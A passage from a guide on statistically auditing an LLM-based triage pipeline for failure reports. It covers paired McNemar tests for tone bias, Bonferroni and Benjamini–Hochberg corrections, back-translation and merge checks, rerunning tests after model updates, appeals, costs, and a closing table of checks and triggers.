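A value this large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). Some papers, such as *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), use a slightly more cautious formula that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That formula gives 7.0 here (p ≈ 0.008).

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the auditor had treated the angry and calm versions as 600 unrelated reports, the same totals of 54 and 38 would have given a p-value of about 0.07, which most researchers wouldn't count as a finding. But the 300 pairs must come from 300 different reports, because ten rewrites of each of 30 reports would contain much less information.

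The size of the effect also matters. The pipeline downgraded 18% of the angry reports and 12.7% of the calm ones, a difference of 5.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 9.0). Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if the whole interval is above 5 points, so this one would not count. A triage team might reasonably choose a lower threshold for reports about deaths or serious injuries.

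McNemar's test can also miss a real effect. If anger makes the model take injuries more seriously but privacy complaints less seriously, the 32 pairs might split 16 to 16, and the statistic would be zero. To detect this, the auditor can submit the calm version twice and count how many verdicts change by chance. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 language models changed about 2% to 9% of their verdicts on one set of prompts when given the same prompt again. In the constructed test, 10.7% of verdicts differ between the versions. If 4% change on a plain repeat, tone probably accounts for most of the difference, but if 10% do, it accounts for almost none.

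### Correcting for many tests

An audit of five features across six failure types involves 30 tests. Even if the pipeline treats all reports fairly, one or two of the tests will probably have a p-value below 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports seven McNemar tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The same calculation gives a 30% chance of at least one false alarm among them.

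The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 30 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0017, so the finding about tone would no longer be significant. Finke and Casper used a somewhat less strict version, Holm–Bonferroni, in their study of whether models favour their developers. Such corrections suit public accusations, where even one false finding can do a lot of damage.

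Lukassen and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false findings to 5% of all findings on average. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is its rank × 0.05 ÷ 30. The limit is 0.0017 for the smallest, 0.0033 for the second and 0.0050 for the third. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts that result as a finding, along with every result that has a smaller p-value. If the p-value for tone, 0.0047, is the third smallest, the tone result counts as a finding.

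This procedure is usually the better choice for triage, where a false finding leads to some extra investigation but an undetected bias can cause the system to miss many serious reports. A result that narrowly fails the correction is worth testing again on new pairs. The auditor should also write down the tests in advance, because someone who tries many ways of dividing up the reports can always find one that looks unfair.

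### Checks for particular steps

**Translation.** In back-translation, a second model translates the English version into the original language, and a native reader compares the result with the reporter's words. If "te levantamos" comes back as "te recogemos", an ordinary phrase for giving someone a lift, the reader will see that the kidnapping threat in the letter from Culiacán has been lost. But if the second model chooses "te levantamos" again, the translation will look accurate, even though an English-speaking reviewer saw only "we'll pick you up". A reader who knows both languages should check the English too.

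Back-translation can also introduce errors. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that it worked well for widely used languages, but texts translated into Zulu and back matched the original wording noticeably less well.

To test merging, the auditor picks merged reports at random, splits up their groups and mixes the reports with others. Reviewers who don't know the original grouping then decide which reports would need the same fix. Picking reports at random is better than picking groups at random, which would make a group of two as likely to come up as a group of two hundred. If reviewers find 5 wrong merges among 100 reports, the true rate of wrong merges is probably between 2% and 11%.

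Running the same report five times reveals verdicts that depend on chance, and the pipeline can send those reports to a person. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Lukassen and colleagues tested a decision model, Kev 4B, that repeated every verdict when it got the same prompts again but was biased in eight of twelve tests, more than any other decision model they tested.

Any change to the triage model or its prompt calls for rerunning all the plants and pairs, because even small changes can affect verdicts. When Lukassen and colleagues rearranged the layout of a request without changing its text, the decision models changed about 5% of their verdicts. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers should test each choice of judge and prompt in every language before using it.

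The team should compare the old and new models on each planted report. A new model might keep 12 that the old one lost and lose 10 that the old one kept. The overall score would barely change, but if those 10 all concern self-harm, the team shouldn't switch yet. Some providers also update a model without changing its name, so a small monthly test is useful even when the team has changed nothing.

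### Auditors, appeals and records

The people who built the triage system shouldn't be its only auditors. They know it best, but they may plant reports that resemble problems they have already fixed. A separate team inside the company can see confidential reports and start quickly. An outside auditor has less reason to protect the company and can bring planted reports that the triage team has never seen. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published an account of its review process. If the company pays the auditor, the contract should let the auditor choose the tests and publish the main results.

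Appeals catch mistakes that nobody thought to test for. For an appeal to work, reporters need to know the verdict, the reason for it and which failure their report was merged with. A person who hasn't seen the first verdict should decide the appeal from the original report. Limiting each reporter to one appeal per report would discourage spam.

But reporters like the pharmacist may give up without appealing, so there can be many mistakes even when there are few appeals. Tracking the failure types and languages of successful appeals is more informative than counting appeals. Each successful appeal also provides a settled case that can be used as a new planted report.

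The pipeline should record the original report, the output of every step, any refusals, the versions of the model and prompt, and every change that a person made to the verdict. The team should restrict access to these records and set a date for deleting them.

These tests mainly take people's time. If a team makes 300 plants at 45 minutes each, then writes and checks five altered versions of 300 reports at ten minutes each, it will spend 475 hours. Running the plants, the altered versions and two copies of each unaltered report makes 2,400 runs, which would cost about $4,800 at Elastic's price of $2 per report. Testing a single step can be much cheaper. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, the 2026 language models cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgments. Later audits also need fewer new reports, so a full rerun after a model update requires little money or work beyond investigating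 the verdicts that changed.

A small team could start by planting reports of its most dangerous failure types and running one paired test, probably of language or tone. The samples and triggers below are suggestions for a team that receives about 10,000 reports a quarter. No study has established the right values for failure reports.

| Check | Error it finds | Sample | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
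| Serious plants | Failure types that the pipeline loses | 30 per type | 3 or more lost | Find the step responsible; have people read similar reports |
| False or trivial plants | Too many harmless reports kept | 100 | Share kept rises by 10 points | Review recent changes to the prompt |
| Paired tests | Verdicts that depend on developer, language, tone, fluency or quotation | 300 pairs per feature | Significant after correction | Change the prompt or hide the feature; retest on new pairs |
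| Back-translation | Lost threats, conditions and hedges | 50 reports per language | Any lost threat or injury | Send that language to native speakers until the fix works |
| Split groups | Wrong merges | 100 merged reports | 5 or more wrong | Reopen the affected groups; stop automatic merging |
| Repeated runs | Verdicts that depend on chance | 100 reports, 5 runs each | Any serious report with mixed verdicts | Send reports with mixed verdicts to a person |
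| Full rerun | New errors after a change of model or prompt | All plants and pairs | Any newly lost serious plant | Delay the change until the team understands the loss |
| Appeals | Mistakes that no test anticipated | Every appeal | 3 successful appeals about one failure type | Recheck closed reports of that type; add new plants |
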